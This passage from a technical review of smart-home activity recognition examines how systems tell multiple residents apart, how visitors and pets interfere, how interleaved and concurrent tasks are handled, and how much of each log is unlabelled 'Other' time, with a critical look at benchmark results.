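The simplest method treats each event separately. Crandall and Cook trained a naive Bayes classifier to identify the most likely resident for each event. *Multioccupant Activity Recognition in Pervasive Smart Home Environments* (Benmansour, Bouchachia and Feham, 2015) lists accuracies of 93.3% and 89.3% for this method on two CASAS datasets.

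A classifier can score well at assigning sensor events to residents if the residents have different habits, such as sleeping in separate bedrooms. But it has learned the habits of two particular people, such as Resident 1 sleeping in the left bedroom, and these don't carry over to a new household. A classifier that uses only which sensor fired also doesn't account for where people are. If Resident 1 triggers 70% of the kitchen events, it will assign every kitchen event to Resident 1, even if that resident's bed sensor fired a second earlier.

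Hidden Markov models add some memory. Phua, Sim and Biswas describe them as the most common approach to recognizing several people's activities. When such a model is used for data association, its hidden state is the identity of whoever triggered the current event, so it keeps no record of residents who aren't triggering any sensors.

The hidden Markov model tracks which resident triggered the last sensor event, but not where the other resident was last. Suppose one resident goes to bed at ten, the other spends an hour in the kitchen, and then the bedroom sensor fires. If consecutive events come from the same person 95% of the time, and both residents use the bedroom equally often, the model assigns a 95% probability that the person in the kitchen triggered the sensor. On the two CASAS datasets, the model scored 94.0% and 90.2%, less than a point better than naive Bayes.

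### Predicting both residents' activities

A model can also skip data association and directly predict what each resident is doing, as in the comparison by Tran and colleagues. They measured accuracy for each resident separately, in addition to the joint accuracy described earlier.

If the individual accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the joint accuracy is at least a₁ + a₂ − 1 and at most the smaller of a₁ and a₂. If errors about one resident were independent of errors about the other, it would be a₁ × a₂, which is given in the last column of the table.

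| Home | Model | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Both | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASAS | Gated recurrent network | 92.3% | 87.7% | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| CASAS | Hidden Markov model | 65.2% | 65.8% | 56.6% | 42.9% |
| ARAS House A | Gated recurrent network | 69.8% | 74.2% | 56.2% | 51.8% |
| ARAS House A | Hidden Markov model | 44.0% | 54.9% | 19.1% | 24.1% |
| ARAS House B | Gated recurrent network | 81.7% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 64.5% |
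| ARAS House B | Hidden Markov model | 79.3% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 61.0% |

The joint figure is always lower because one wrong label makes the pair wrong. The gap is smaller when the errors happen at the same time. In House A, the hidden Markov model labelled each man correctly roughly half the time, but both correctly at once less than a fifth of the time. In House B, its errors about the married couple mostly coincided. This may be because the couple were often asleep or out together, so the model got long periods right for both.

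These figures are from 2018 and come from short tests. The CASAS data consist of 26 recordings. Tran and colleagues call them days, but Chen and colleagues describe them as sessions, each with a different pair of people doing the same 15 activities, so the single test day was one pair's session. At least one other figure in the study must be wrong. For a conditional random field, a relative of the hidden Markov model, Tran and colleagues report accuracies of 88.4% and 89.3% for the individual residents of House B and 76.2% for both at once, but the individual figures imply a joint accuracy of at least 77.7%.

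On average, models that predicted both residents' activities as one combined label did better than models with a separate output for each resident, even at recognizing each resident's activities. One resident's activity is evidence about the other's, since people eat together and wait for the bathroom. Benmansour and colleagues list a similar result by Chiang and co-workers on the CASAS sessions. Joint accuracy was 61.8% with an independent hidden Markov model for each resident, 74.9% when they linked the two models, and 78.3% with a more elaborate network.

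But combined labels also tie a recognizer more closely to its source home. With 27 activities per resident, there are 729 possible pairs, and the training log contains only the pairs this couple happened to combine. The model also has a fixed number of residents, so it can't represent a guest.

### Tracking everyone at once

Wilson and Atkeson put the whole household into the model's state in 2005. At time *t*, the state is

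S_t = {s¹, s², …, s^K}

where each *s* is one of the K residents' location and activity. If someone was last in bed, that stays in the state while others trigger the sensors. A separate hidden Markov model describes each resident's movements, so researchers can train it on simpler data from people living alone.

To avoid checking every possible assignment, they used a particle filter. Each particle is one guess at who triggered all the events so far. When a new event arrives, the program does the following:

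1. For each particle, it picks a resident who might have triggered the event and updates that person's location.
2. It gives the particle more weight if the event was likely under that guess.
3. It copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights.

With a few hundred particles, the program follows a few hundred possible histories instead of a million. It can drop the correct history if an early event makes that history look unlikely. More residents mean more possible histories, so the program needs more particles to keep the correct one, and the number soon becomes impractical.

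Benmansour and colleagues report that in Wilson and Atkeson's simulations, accuracy fell from 100% with one resident to 82% with four when the model was trained beforehand, and to 67% when it learned during use. On real data, accuracy was 85.3% for one person, 82.1% for two and 86.4% for three. Three people should be harder to track than two, so the recordings probably differed in other ways. The activities were also very simple, such as whether a person was moving.

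Wang and Cook's sMRT replaces the discrete rooms with a continuous space and uses Word2Vec to give each sensor a position in it. It treats each resident as a point moving through this space and follows the points with a filter designed to track physical objects. The method allows residents to come and go, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of people.

People at home move less steadily than aircraft. Someone who sits down to read may trigger no sensors for an hour, then go straight to the kitchen. During that hour, the filter's estimate of the person's position becomes less and less certain. Eventually the filter drops the track, and the next event appears to come from somebody new. In tests by Chen and colleagues on sparse sensor data, sMRT's estimate of the number of people in a stretch of 30 events was off by 15 on average, although no more than four people were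 there.

### Keeping a history for each resident

Language models can also keep track of silent residents. In LAHAR, an earlier system by Chen and co-workers, GPT-4o keeps a written summary of what each resident was last doing and uses it to interpret the next event. This follows the logic of Wilson and Atkeson's approach but does not need thousands of particles. However, querying a large model at every event is slow and expensive, and LAHAR makes little use of training data from the home.

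Chen and colleagues (2026) train a smaller model for the task. Its input is a list of each resident's recent events, followed by the new event. It outputs a probability for each known resident and for a person it hasn't seen before. The program then adds the event to the history of everyone whose probability exceeds 50%.

Chen and colleagues train the model by behaviour cloning, which means it learns to copy human annotators' assignments. They shuffle the order of the residents during training, so the model can't learn that "Resident 1" uses the desk, only that the person last seen near the desk is likely to use it next. This makes the model less dependent on particular people than the naive Bayes classifier.

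They built two versions. One is a small transformer, a network based on attention, trained from scratch. The other is Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, which also receives a written description of the floor plan and sensors. They tested both on three datasets:

- CASAS, the 26 two-person sessions that Tran and colleagues used, has 37 sensors, mostly motion detectors on the ceiling.
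- MARBLE has 76 scripted sessions with one to four people and 16 sensors, nine of them pressure mats on seats.
- MuRAL has 21 unscripted sessions with two to four people, who enter and leave freely.

ARAS was unsuitable because its annotations give each resident's activity but not who triggered each event.

The table shows the share of events that each system assigned correctly within windows of 16 events. The first row is a baseline that assigns every event to one person.

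| System | CASAS | MARBLE | MuRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to one person | 58.0% | 72.9% | 55.1% |
| sMRT | 56.1% | 11.9% | 52.9% |
| LAHAR | Not tested | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| Transformer | 75.7% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | Not tested | 82.4% | 77.3% |

The new models clearly beat the others, but in MARBLE, where many sessions have just one person, they beat the baseline by only 6 to 10 points. They had an advantage over sMRT and LAHAR because they trained on labelled sessions from the same place as the test sessions. Chen and colleagues split sessions randomly between training and testing, so the models were tested in the homes they were trained in, although each CASAS session involved a new pair of people.

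Chen and colleagues searched for the best number of past events to keep for each resident and settled on 1 in MuRAL, 9 in CASAS and 11 in MARBLE. In MuRAL, the useful information seems to have been each person's last known location, however long ago it was recorded.

### Swapped identities

To score well in the table, a system only has to tell residents apart within each window. Chen and colleagues rename the residents A, B and so on by order of appearance in each window, in both the prediction and the correct answer. A system that swapped a husband and wife at breakfast and kept them swapped all day, but made no other mistakes, would score 100% in every window after the swap. This is a fair way to measure whether a system separates two people, but it doesn't measure whether the system could tell a doctor which of them has stopped eating.

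Longer windows reveal more of the swaps. In MuRAL, the transformer's accuracy falls from 90.8% in the shortest windows to 45.7% in windows of 128 events. One wrong assignment puts an event in the wrong person's history, which makes another wrong assignment more likely. Behaviour cloning makes this worse because the model trains only on correct histories and never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

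In one session, two people came home together, and one put a bag on the living-room couch and went to the bathroom. The couch sensor had a built-in delay, so it switched off only one second before the bathroom sensor switched on. The language model attributed the bathroom visit to the other person, probably because nobody could walk that far in a second. It then confused the two people with each other for most of the next eight minutes. Sensor delays vary by make, so a model that has learned one home's delays could make this mistake more often in another home.

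Postponing the decision about who triggered an event helps a little. In one CASAS session, the transformer gave the first event an 86.5% probability of coming from resident A and 50.7% of coming from B. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that the event came from both residents is 0.865 × 0.507, or 43.9%, and the chance that it came from A alone is 0.865 × 0.493, or 42.6%. The program chose both residents, which placed B in the wrong part of the home and led to another error four events later. Beam search, which keeps several possible histories and chooses between them later, assigned the first event and the later one correctly. With four histories, accuracy in CASAS rose only from 75.7% to 76.0%, but the average run of correct assignments before the first error grew from 6.2 events to 6.8.

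Events that several people trigger together remain difficult. They make up 14.4% of the events in CASAS and 8.5% in MuRAL. The transformer found the right number of people for 35% of them in CASAS and 42% in MuRAL, and it usually assigned the rest to one person.

Chen and colleagues also checked how these errors would affect a health monitor that adds up the time each resident spends on each activity. They gave the monitor perfect activity labels, so all the errors came from data association. Over eight CASAS sessions, the totals for the first five activities were within 7% of the truth. Most totals for the later activities were 11% to 48% too low, and one was 157% too high. In one session, the system credited Resident 1 with 273 seconds of an activity that only Resident 2 had done. Resident 1's activities add up to 18 to 31 minutes per session, so the identities became unreliable within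 half an hour. A health monitor would have to track identities correctly for months or re-establish them regularly.

### Moving the tracker to another home

The language-model version can run in a home it wasn't trained in, because the prompt includes the new home's floor plan and sensor descriptions. Chen and colleagues trained it on MARBLE and tested it on MuRAL, then did the reverse.

| Training | Accuracy in MARBLE | Error in number of people, MARBLE | Accuracy in MuRAL | Error in number of people, MuRAL |
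|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 1.54 | 46.0% | 1.23 |
| The other dataset | 76.5% | 0.73 | 69.5% | 0.61 |
| The same dataset | 82.4% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.26 |

The model transferred fairly well from MARBLE to MuRAL. Its accuracy was 8 points lower than with local training but 14 points higher than with everything assigned to one person, so it had learned something about tracking people that applied in both places.

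In the other direction, accuracy fell by only 6 points, but this is misleading because the model assigned most events to a single person, which scores 72.9% in MARBLE anyway. Its average error in the number of people was 0.73, close to the 0.79 of a program that always answers "one". The recognizers from Aruba got a respectable score in Milan in a similar way, by mostly answering "Other". Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted too closely to MuRAL's complicated sessions.

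Two transfers between two datasets are too few to show how well trackers generalize. Both places also had unusually helpful sensors, such as a pressure mat on each seat in MARBLE. Chen and colleagues note that few ordinary homes have such equipment. They add that their method needs someone to label who triggered each event, which is impractical without volunteers, and call their work "a technical foundation rather than a deployment-ready solution".

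Rahman, Mousavi and colleagues (2022) reported higher scores in *Enabling Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation in Multi-inhabitants Smart Home Activity Learning*, but their study is weaker evidence about shared homes because the recognizer gave each window of sensor data one activity and didn't try to work out whose it was. They moved recognizers between three single-resident CASAS homes and a CASAS site that they list as having 40 inhabitants. With labels for 10% of the target data, their method reached 89% to 93%, about the same as between the single-resident homes.

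Overlapping windows probably raised the scores too. Each window held 10 events and started one event after the previous window, so it overlapped with up to 18 others. If Rahman and colleagues chose the labelled windows individually at random, about 85% of the test windows (1 − 0.9¹⁸) shared events with at least one labelled window.

### Visitors

A visitor changes the number of people in the home, often for only an hour or two. A recognizer built for one resident cannot represent this change, so it attributes the visitor's events to the resident. Suppose a woman usually goes to the bathroom twice a night, and her visiting daughter does the same. The log shows four visits by the mother, which could look like the start of a health problem.

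A recognizer can have a good average score even in a home with regular visitors. The resident of the Aruba home often had children and grandchildren over, yet recognizers trained there still do better than in most other homes. But an average over 219 days can hide many errors made during visits, and people will soon be annoyed by an alarm that goes off whenever family comes over.

One way to detect visitors is to count people at the door. *In-Home Positioning for Remote Home Health Monitoring in Older Adults* (Chan, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reviews an infrared doorway sensor that was 89% accurate for one person and 81% for two. To keep count, a system has to get both the arrival and the departure right. If the errors are independent, it would do so for two people only 0.81² = 66% of the time. After a missed departure, it would go on counting a guest who had left. Chen and colleagues suggest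 resetting a tracker when the home appears to be empty, which would also clear this error, though it works less well for a resident who rarely goes out.

The other way is to infer the number of people from the sensors inside the home. *Tracking Systems for Multiple Smart Home*, from the CASAS group, proposes using the sensors' locations and the timing of events, but leaves open whether the result would be good enough for activity recognition. The inference is easy in the invented log at the start of this section, because one person couldn't have triggered all the events. A guest who sits beside the resident on the sofa is much harder to detect, because one motion sensor covers both of them.

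MuRAL provides a better test of this than CASAS. Nearly every stretch of 30 events in CASAS involves two people, since a program that always answers "one person" is off by 0.995 people on average. A model can therefore learn to answer "two" without detecting anyone. In MuRAL, people come and go, and the average number in a stretch is about 2.6. The fine-tuned language model was off by 0.26 people on MuRAL, and LAHAR by 0.57.

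In the session with the bag on the couch, a third person opened the main door about seven minutes after the first two came in, then went to a bedroom. The model detected a new person and correctly assigned all five of that person's events in the published excerpt, even though it still had the other two people swapped. An arrival through the main door while everyone else is sitting down is probably the easiest case. The model might do worse with a visitor whom a resident lets in, because both people are then at the door.

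Wearable tags would identify the residents, but Benmansour and colleagues point out that older people may refuse to wear them, forget them or let the batteries run out. Visitors are even less likely to wear them.

### Pets

A pet adds movement that isn't part of any human activity, and this misleads a recognizer most when the resident is still. In the earlier naive Bayes example, cooking was about 12 times as probable as sleeping when only the kitchen sensor fired during a time window, so the recognizer can mistake a cat walking through the kitchen at night for someone cooking. If the resident also turns over during that window and triggers the bedroom sensor, sleeping becomes nearly three times as probable as cooking.

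Training in a home with a cat reduces this error, because the model learns that the kitchen sensor sometimes fires during sleep. If the sensor fires in 20% of sleeping windows instead of 2%, the two scores are almost equal. But the recognizer also learns the cat's habits, so in a home without a cat it would give too little weight to the kitchen sensor when the resident really is in the kitchen at night.

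Milan is the best-known home with one resident and a pet, and recognizers do badly there even when they are trained on its data. Interference from the pet could explain this, but the evidence is weak because Milan also has a much shorter log than Aruba, and the log doesn't mark which events the pet triggered. To measure a pet's effect, researchers could add realistic pet movements to the log of a home without one and see how far the scores fall.

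Chen and colleagues similarly added random events to the CASAS sessions, labelled them as belonging to nobody and included them in training. The transformer's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.5% with 1% noise, to 70.1% with 5% and to 58.1% with 10%, which is no better than assigning every event to one person. With 10% noise, the model correctly ignored half of the false events but also discarded 11% of the real ones. Adding 1% noise lowered sMRT's accuracy from 56.1% to 23.2%.

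A pet could easily add more than 10% to the number of events in a log, especially if the resident is often out. But a dog doesn't move at random. It walks from room to room along the same routes as a person, so a tracker might treat it as another resident. That would help if the recognizer then ignored the dog's events, but the experiment used random noise, so it can't show whether this would happen.

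### The homes that monitoring studies leave out

Health researchers have mostly avoided these problems by choosing suitable homes. *A system for monitoring the functional status of older adults* describes a study of 20 people aged 75 or over. To take part, they had to live alone and have no free-roaming pets. *Real-Time Detection of Behavioral Anomalies of Older People Using Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a trial with 25 participants, also requires them to live alone.

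In *Automatic assessment of functional health decline in older adults*, Alberdi Aramendi, Weakley and colleagues (2018) tried to detect declining health from smart-home data on 29 older adults, collected for more than two years on average. They used a recognizer to label activities. According to Chen and colleagues, Alberdi Aramendi's team discarded all the data from two-resident homes because they couldn't reliably separate the residents' activities. The measures included time spent cooking and the number of bathroom visits at night, which are of little use for assessing one resident's health if the other might have done the cooking or made the visits.

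Researchers rarely test for this. The review by Chan and colleagues covers 46 studies of technologies that locate older people in their homes, including wearable tags as well as fixed sensors. Of the 36 studies that focused on the technology, only five reported how accurately it detected or distinguished several people. The other ten studies involved relevant groups of older people. In one of these, with five women living alone, the researchers were concerned that other people in the home had compromised the data. Chen and colleagues conclude from the review that no clinical study with ambient sensors had validated its system in realistic shared homes. The review's search ended in May 2022, so later work isn't covered.

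Some researchers do include couples. *Differences in Life Space Activity Patterns Between Older Adults* (2023) compares one-person with two-person homes, using data from a project with 232 homes. Participants filled in a weekly questionnaire, and the researchers excluded any day with an overnight visitor, as well as all data recorded after someone had moved in or out for more than a month. They did not exclude days with only daytime visitors, such as a daughter who comes over and cooks lunch.

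## Interleaved and concurrent tasks

Even someone who lives alone often has two tasks under way. In interleaved tasks, the person switches between them, such as by leaving the stove to answer the phone and then returning to cooking. Concurrent tasks happen at the same time, such as cooking while watching television. Kim, Helal and Cook give similar examples and list both among the challenges for activity recognition.

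An invented evening contains both kinds:

| Time | Event | What the resident is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | television ON | Watching television |
| 18:02 | fridge door OPEN | Cooking and watching television |
| 18:03 | stove ON | Cooking and watching television |
| 18:06 | phone lifted | Talking on the phone |
| 18:10 | phone replaced | Ending the call |
| 18:10 | kitchen motion ON | Cooking and watching television |
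| 18:18 | stove OFF | Watching television |
| 18:20 | television OFF | Nothing on the list |

In these 20 minutes the resident watches television for 16 minutes, cooks for 12 and talks on the phone for 4, which adds up to 32 minutes of activity. However much training data it has, a recognizer that gives one label at a time can report at most 20 of those 32 minutes, or 63%, and can give the complete answer only for the eight minutes when the resident does only one thing.

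Annotations may hide a recognizer's failure to detect concurrent activities. In the ARAS homes, each button press ended the previous activity, so the labels can't record one person doing two things at once. A recognizer that output only "cooking" for someone who was also watching television could be scored as correct.

Interleaving causes a different problem. One label at a time is enough to describe cooking, then a phone call, then more cooking, but an ordinary hidden Markov model treats the return to cooking as a fresh start. Its probability of cooking after a phone call is the same whether or not the resident was cooking before the call. A program that counted meals by counting stretches of "cooking" would also count this interrupted meal as two.

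A fixed window mixes the two tasks. A four-event window ending with the kitchen motion at 18:10 contains the stove, both phone events and the motion. Cutting the window at the end of the call leaves only the motion, which would also fit someone fetching a glass of water. Losing the earlier evidence is a risk for LastAct, which mostly ignores events from before the latest activity. That works well when one activity simply follows another, but the best evidence about a resumed task may come from before the interruption.

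### Remembering each suspended task

Modayil, Bai and Kautz (2008), in *Improving the Recognition of Interleaved Activities*, add the missing memory to a hidden Markov model. The hidden state consists of the current activity and, for every activity, the last object the person used in it. During the invented phone call, the state would still hold the stove as the last object used for cooking. The model scores each possible next step as

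P(next activity | current activity) × P(next object | next activity, last object used in that activity)

Only the activity that continues gets a new "last object". The others keep theirs until the person returns to them.

In a simulation, someone makes a stir-fry and then jello, stirring each for five minutes with the same spoon and stopping every minute for a drink of water. After each drink, the spoon fits both dishes equally well, so the ordinary model has no basis for choosing between them. The interleaved model has a record that the spoon was last used for the stir-fry and that the jello, which starts with opening a packet, hasn't begun. It labelled the whole simulation correctly, while the ordinary model labelled 66% of it correctly.

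With 11 activities and 43 kinds of object, there are 11 × 43¹¹ possible states, or about 10¹⁹. Modayil and colleagues therefore keep only 11 histories at any time, the most probable one for each possible current activity. In their test on real data, the history they kept had the correct last object at 87% of the switches between activities.

The real data came from *Fine-Grained Activity Recognition by Aggregating Abstract Object Usage* (Patterson, Fox and colleagues, 2005). One of the researchers carried out 11 morning activities, such as making tea, boiling eggs and setting the table, while wearing gloves that detected radio tags on 60 objects. The researcher did each activity twice by itself, then all of them together on 10 mornings.

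The list of activities was fixed, but the way they were interleaved was only partly planned. The researcher worked on one task while waiting for another, for example while water boiled, and some interruptions, such as phone calls, came at uncontrolled times. Uninterrupted stretches of a task averaged 74 seconds.

For each of the ten mornings, Modayil and colleagues trained on the other nine and tested on that one. The table shows the share of object readings each method mislabelled.

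| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Each object by itself, ignoring the order | 13.4% |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model, using the whole recording | 4.5% |
| Interleaved model, using only earlier readings | 2.9% |
| Interleaved model, using the whole recording | 1.2% |

The memory removed nearly three quarters of the ordinary model's errors. It helped even when the interleaved model had to label each reading without access to later ones, as a live system must.

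A larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Patterson and colleagues had already tried one with a separate state for each combination of activity and object, 660 in all. It kept a record of the last object only for the current activity, so each switch erased the record of where the previous activity had stopped. It also needed 660², or 435,600, transition probabilities, far more than could be estimated from ten mornings of data. It labelled the activity correctly 87% of the time, compared with 88% for a model with 11 states. The interleaved model needs only about 20,000 numbers, because it learns the steps of each task separately from the switches between tasks.

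These results may not carry over to ambient sensors. The gloves identified what the person touched, which alone was enough to label 87% of the readings. A kitchen motion sensor is more like the shared spoon, since it fires during cooking, washing up and taking medicine. Memory should then matter more, but the model is also more likely to assign an event to the wrong task and store the wrong last step. Modayil and colleagues suggest using their model with other kinds of sensors, but their experiment doesn't test this.

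### Recognizing mixtures without training on them

The interleaved model learned from mornings when the person mixed tasks, but training data can cover only a small part of the possible mixtures. If two tasks have five steps each, and each task's steps stay in order, the ten steps can be arranged in 252 ways. With three such tasks, there are 756,756 arrangements.

*epSICAR* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2009) needs no examples of interleaved or concurrent activities because it trains only on activities that people did one after another. It searches for emerging patterns, which are combinations of sensor readings that are much more common in one activity than in the others. For example, if readings from a cup and a kettle occur together in 60% of tea-making sessions and 2% of sessions of other activities, the combination is 30 times as common in tea-making. A phone call in the middle of making tea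 adds other readings but doesn't remove those from the cup or the kettle, so the program can still find the pattern if it searches a long enough stretch of sensor data.

In tests in a real smart home, with the log divided into 15-second slices, Gu and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Type of activity | epSICAR (2009) | Later version (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 91.0% | 91.0% |
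| Interleaved | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Concurrent | 78.6% | 82.5% |

The later figures come from *A pattern mining approach to sensor-based human activity recognition* (2011), which uses the same approach.

Interleaving lowered accuracy by only 3 percentage points, even though the program had never trained on it. Concurrent activities lowered it by 12 points in the first version and 8 in the second. This difference makes sense because interleaved tasks still leave many slices with events from only one task, while concurrent tasks put both sets of events in the same slice. These accuracies don't measure how well the program would handle a new resident's habits with cups and kettles, since its patterns still come from the people in the training data.

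### Reporting two activities at once

A multi-label recognizer can report cooking and television together because it estimates separately whether each activity is happening. Most of the neural networks in earlier sections instead choose among labels whose probabilities add up to 100%, so cooking and television can't both be above 50%. A multi-label recognizer could give television 90% and cooking 80% at 18:03, and report both. It also doesn't need a separate label for each of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations of 11 activities.

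Separate answers ignore how activities relate to each other. People often watch television while eating, but seldom while showering. Hu and Yang (2008), in *CIGAR*, take such relations into account when they infer a person's goals, in two stages:

1. A skip-chain conditional random field handles interleaving. An ordinary chain links each step only to its neighbours, whereas a skip chain also links steps that are further apart. In the invented evening, it could link the kitchen motion after the call to the stove event before it.
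2. A correlation graph handles concurrency. It represents how goals relate to each other, and the program uses it to adjust their probabilities. If cooking is almost certain and television has a probability of 45%, a positive correlation could raise television above 50%.

Hu and Yang keep the two stages separate because a single model of both would be much harder to train. They report better accuracy on several real-world datasets from wireless and sensor networks.

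Some recognizers built for other purposes could also report two activities at once. Wemlinger and Holder's SCEAR, for example, has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each activity, so several can return "yes" at the same moment. But an F1 score for each activity doesn't measure how often a recognizer gets a combination right. In the invented evening, a recognizer could detect most of the cooking and most of the television watching but still miss many of the minutes when they overlap.

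To measure this, a test needs overlapping annotations and a score for the complete set of activities at each moment, similar to the joint accuracy for two residents. A separate score for each activity is still useful, because a recognizer that detects the cooking but misses the television is better than one that detects neither.

### Using rules to join up an interrupted task

Hand-written knowledge can connect the two halves of an interrupted task without examples of interruptions. *Recognizing Interleaved and Concurrent Activities* (Helaoui, Niepert and Stuckenschmidt, 2011) takes a statistical-relational approach, which combines logical relations with probabilities. POLARIS uses a model of this type, a Markov logic network.

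*Unsupervised Recognition of Interleaved Activities of Daily Living* (Riboni, Sztyler and colleagues, 2016) presented the forerunner of POLARIS. Like POLARIS, the program makes first guesses with an ontology and then revises them. The paper reports that, on real-world datasets, the program was about as accurate as leading methods trained on labelled data. Civitarese and colleagues later extended the approach to run live.

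Suppose that in the invented evening the resident opens the cutlery drawer after the call. This could be part of the dinner already on the stove or part of a second hot meal. If the ontology specifies that every hot meal includes switching on the stove, the program can rule out a second hot meal because the stove came on only once. It can then report one interrupted dinner instead of two short ones.

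Rules can also penalize interleaving, as does the POLARIS rule that favours a single activity for events close together in time. Suppose each switch between tasks breaks this rule once, and the rule has a weight of 2. Leaving the stove for a phone call and returning to it takes two switches, which makes the interleaved explanation less probable by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The phone sensor could easily provide enough evidence to overcome this, but a motion sensor beside the phone might not, in which case the program would label the call as cooking.

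Whoever sets the weight has to estimate how often residents switch tasks. A resident who moves constantly between tasks needs a lower weight than one who finishes each task before starting the next. The ontology is portable, but a weight chosen for one household may not suit another.

### Windows that span two activities

Little research in the field dealt with overlapping tasks. Ye, Stevenson and Dobson (2015) observed in *KCAR* that existing work mainly dealt with one person doing one activity at a time, in data that researchers had closely scripted or already segmented.

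*MARAuder's Map* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of the problem on continuous logs. It draws each sensor event on a floor plan, much as LastAct does, and adds the time of day and the day of the week. An LSTM with attention then processes the sequence, giving more weight to the most informative events when it predicts the label.

Most of the windows are 60 events long, and each takes the activity label of its last event. In one example, a resident stops reading to check the laundry and then goes back to reading. If the window covers all three stretches, the correct label is "reading". The recognizer doesn't have to report the laundry, and it couldn't report two concurrent activities.

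The share of windows that mix activities rises from 17% for 20-event windows to about 44% for 80-event windows. *MARAuder's Map* reports results for all windows and for mixed windows alone. The table gives macro F1 in Milan and the same methods' scores in the LastAct study's raw-stream test, which used later days for testing.

| Recognizer | All windows | Mixed windows | LastAct's raw-stream test |
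|---|---|---|---|
| DCNN | 51.3 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepCASAS | 63.8 | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| TCN | 68.3 | 63.7 | 34.4 |
| MARAuder's Map | 86.3 | 83.9 | Not tested |

The new recognizer did best on both sets of windows, and its score was only 2 points lower on mixed ones. Attention seems to help limit this drop, since adding it raised accuracy more on mixed windows (from 86.1% to 88.4%) than on all windows (from 91.3% to 92.7%).

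However, the scores probably overstate how well the methods would perform in a live system. *MARAuder's Map* doesn't specify how it divided the windows between training and testing. Each window starts six events after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 54 of their 60 events. If the split was random, most test windows had a near copy in the training data. This would help explain why the three older methods scored 16 to 34 points higher than in the LastAct study, although that study also used longer windows and left out "Other".

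Giving the recognizer the month and the day of the month raised its accuracy in Milan from 90.0% to 92.6%. Giving it the weekday and the hour helped by the same amount. The hour is useful because people have routines, but the month and day together identify a single date, since Milan's log covers only 82 days. Knowing the date should help very little unless the training data contained other windows from that same date, in which case it would help a lot.

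Even a perfect split wouldn't make this a full test of interleaving, because most mixed windows may contain an ordinary change from one activity to the next, such as getting out of bed and going to the bathroom. A resumed task is harder to recognize because the useful events lie on both sides of the interruption. *MARAuder's Map* doesn't score resumed tasks separately. A researcher could do so by selecting the windows in which the last activity also appears earlier, with another activity in between.

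Language models can also reconnect an interrupted task. TRACE's second prompt instructs the model to do this and includes enough recent history to show that dinner was on the stove before the call. But the model also removes brief changes that seem implausible, and it could mistake a two-minute phone call during cooking for one, especially if the phone has no sensor.

### When another person mixes the tasks

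People differ in how they mix tasks. One resident may wash up while the pasta boils, and another may read. A recognizer trained on the first resident's routine would wrongly predict washing up after the second resident turns on the stove, even if both cook pasta the same way.

The test by Modayil and colleagues doesn't measure this difference, because the same person supplied the training and test mornings. The interleaved model's error was 3.7% after one morning of training data and 1.2% after nine, so it needed very little data to learn this person's habits in this kitchen. The result doesn't show how accurate the model would be for someone else in another kitchen.

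*MARAuder's Map* also trains and tests within each home, and leaves transfer between homes to future work. Some of its success depends on one resident's timetable. In Milan, taking medicine triggers many of the same kitchen sensors as cooking, and the recognizer tells them apart partly by time of day. The resident usually takes morning medicine between 7 and 10, and evening medicine between about 7 and 9. A new resident who takes pills with lunch would not fit either pattern.

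The laboratory comparison by Civitarese and colleagues, in which 21 people could mix their tasks, comes closest to testing a recognizer on a new person. A random forest labelled each person's data after training only on the other 20, and its F1 averaged 77. A recognizer can therefore do reasonably well on mixtures by a person who wasn't in its training data, at least when it was trained on 20 others doing the same tasks in the same apartment.

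That score doesn't isolate the effect of interleaving, because the people also differed in how they did each task. None of these three studies trained on one resident's interleaving and tested on another resident in another home, so they don't show how much accuracy a recognizer loses when the layout, the sensors and the way of mixing tasks all change together.

A model's design affects how much it would have to relearn for a new resident. In the interleaved model with 11 activities and 43 kinds of object, the table of switches between activities has 11² = 121 entries, and the tables for the steps within activities have 11 × 43² = 20,339. If a new resident makes tea and eggs the same way as the previous one but switches between them differently, only the 121 entries need to change. *Modeling Interleaved Hidden Processes* similarly separates the steps of an activity from the switching among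 activities, and lists having fewer parameters as one advantage of this approach.

The two kinds of habit are harder to separate in an ordinary model with a single set of states. An installer might have to collect new examples of whole mornings, even though the training data already covered the resident's way of making tea.

People also differ in which activities they do at the same time. If a source resident always watches television during dinner, CIGAR's correlation graph could contain a strong link between the two. If a new resident eats without television, that link would wrongly raise the estimated probability of television whenever dinner began. Predicting each activity separately would avoid this error but lose useful evidence in homes where residents share the habit. An installer could ask new residents which activities they most often combine.

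Researchers could use the 21 laboratory recordings to test more directly how well a model of interleaving transfers to another person. Training on each person and testing on each of the others would give 420 pairs. For each pair, they could compare the interleaved model with an ordinary hidden Markov model to see whether remembering suspended tasks still helps when somebody else is doing them. Because the apartment and its sensors would be the same throughout, differences between the pairs would come from the people rather than the building.

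## Unlabelled time and activities the recognizer was never taught

Roughly half the events in a typical smart-home log belong to no named activity, and researchers usually label them "Other". A recognizer in daily use has to process these events too, and it can easily mistake them for activities it was trained to recognize.

### What "Other" contains

Some unlabelled time is movement between activities. *Smart home-assisted anomaly detection system for older adults* reproduces about ten seconds of a CASAS log in which the label changes from dressing to "Other", then alternates between "Other" and personal hygiene. The bathroom sensor sends the same ON message twice, six seconds apart, but the first is labelled "Other" and the second "Personal hygiene".

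Other events come from activities that aren't on the list. According to *Self-supervised New Activity Detection in Sensor-based Smart Environments* (2024), the American Time Use Survey distinguishes more than 462 daily activities. Many of them happen outside the home, but a list of about a dozen, like Aruba's, leaves out most of the activities people do at home.

The rest comes from gaps in the annotations. Bouchabou and colleagues point out that if an annotator overlooked a meal, its events count as "Other", and a recognizer that correctly labels them "eating" is scored as wrong.

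The size of "Other" varies a lot between homes. Karpekov, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, separate the events with no annotation from those whose annotation fits none of their standard categories:

| Home | No annotation | Annotated, but "Other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 33% | 5% | 38% |
| Aruba | 53% | 0.03% | 53% |
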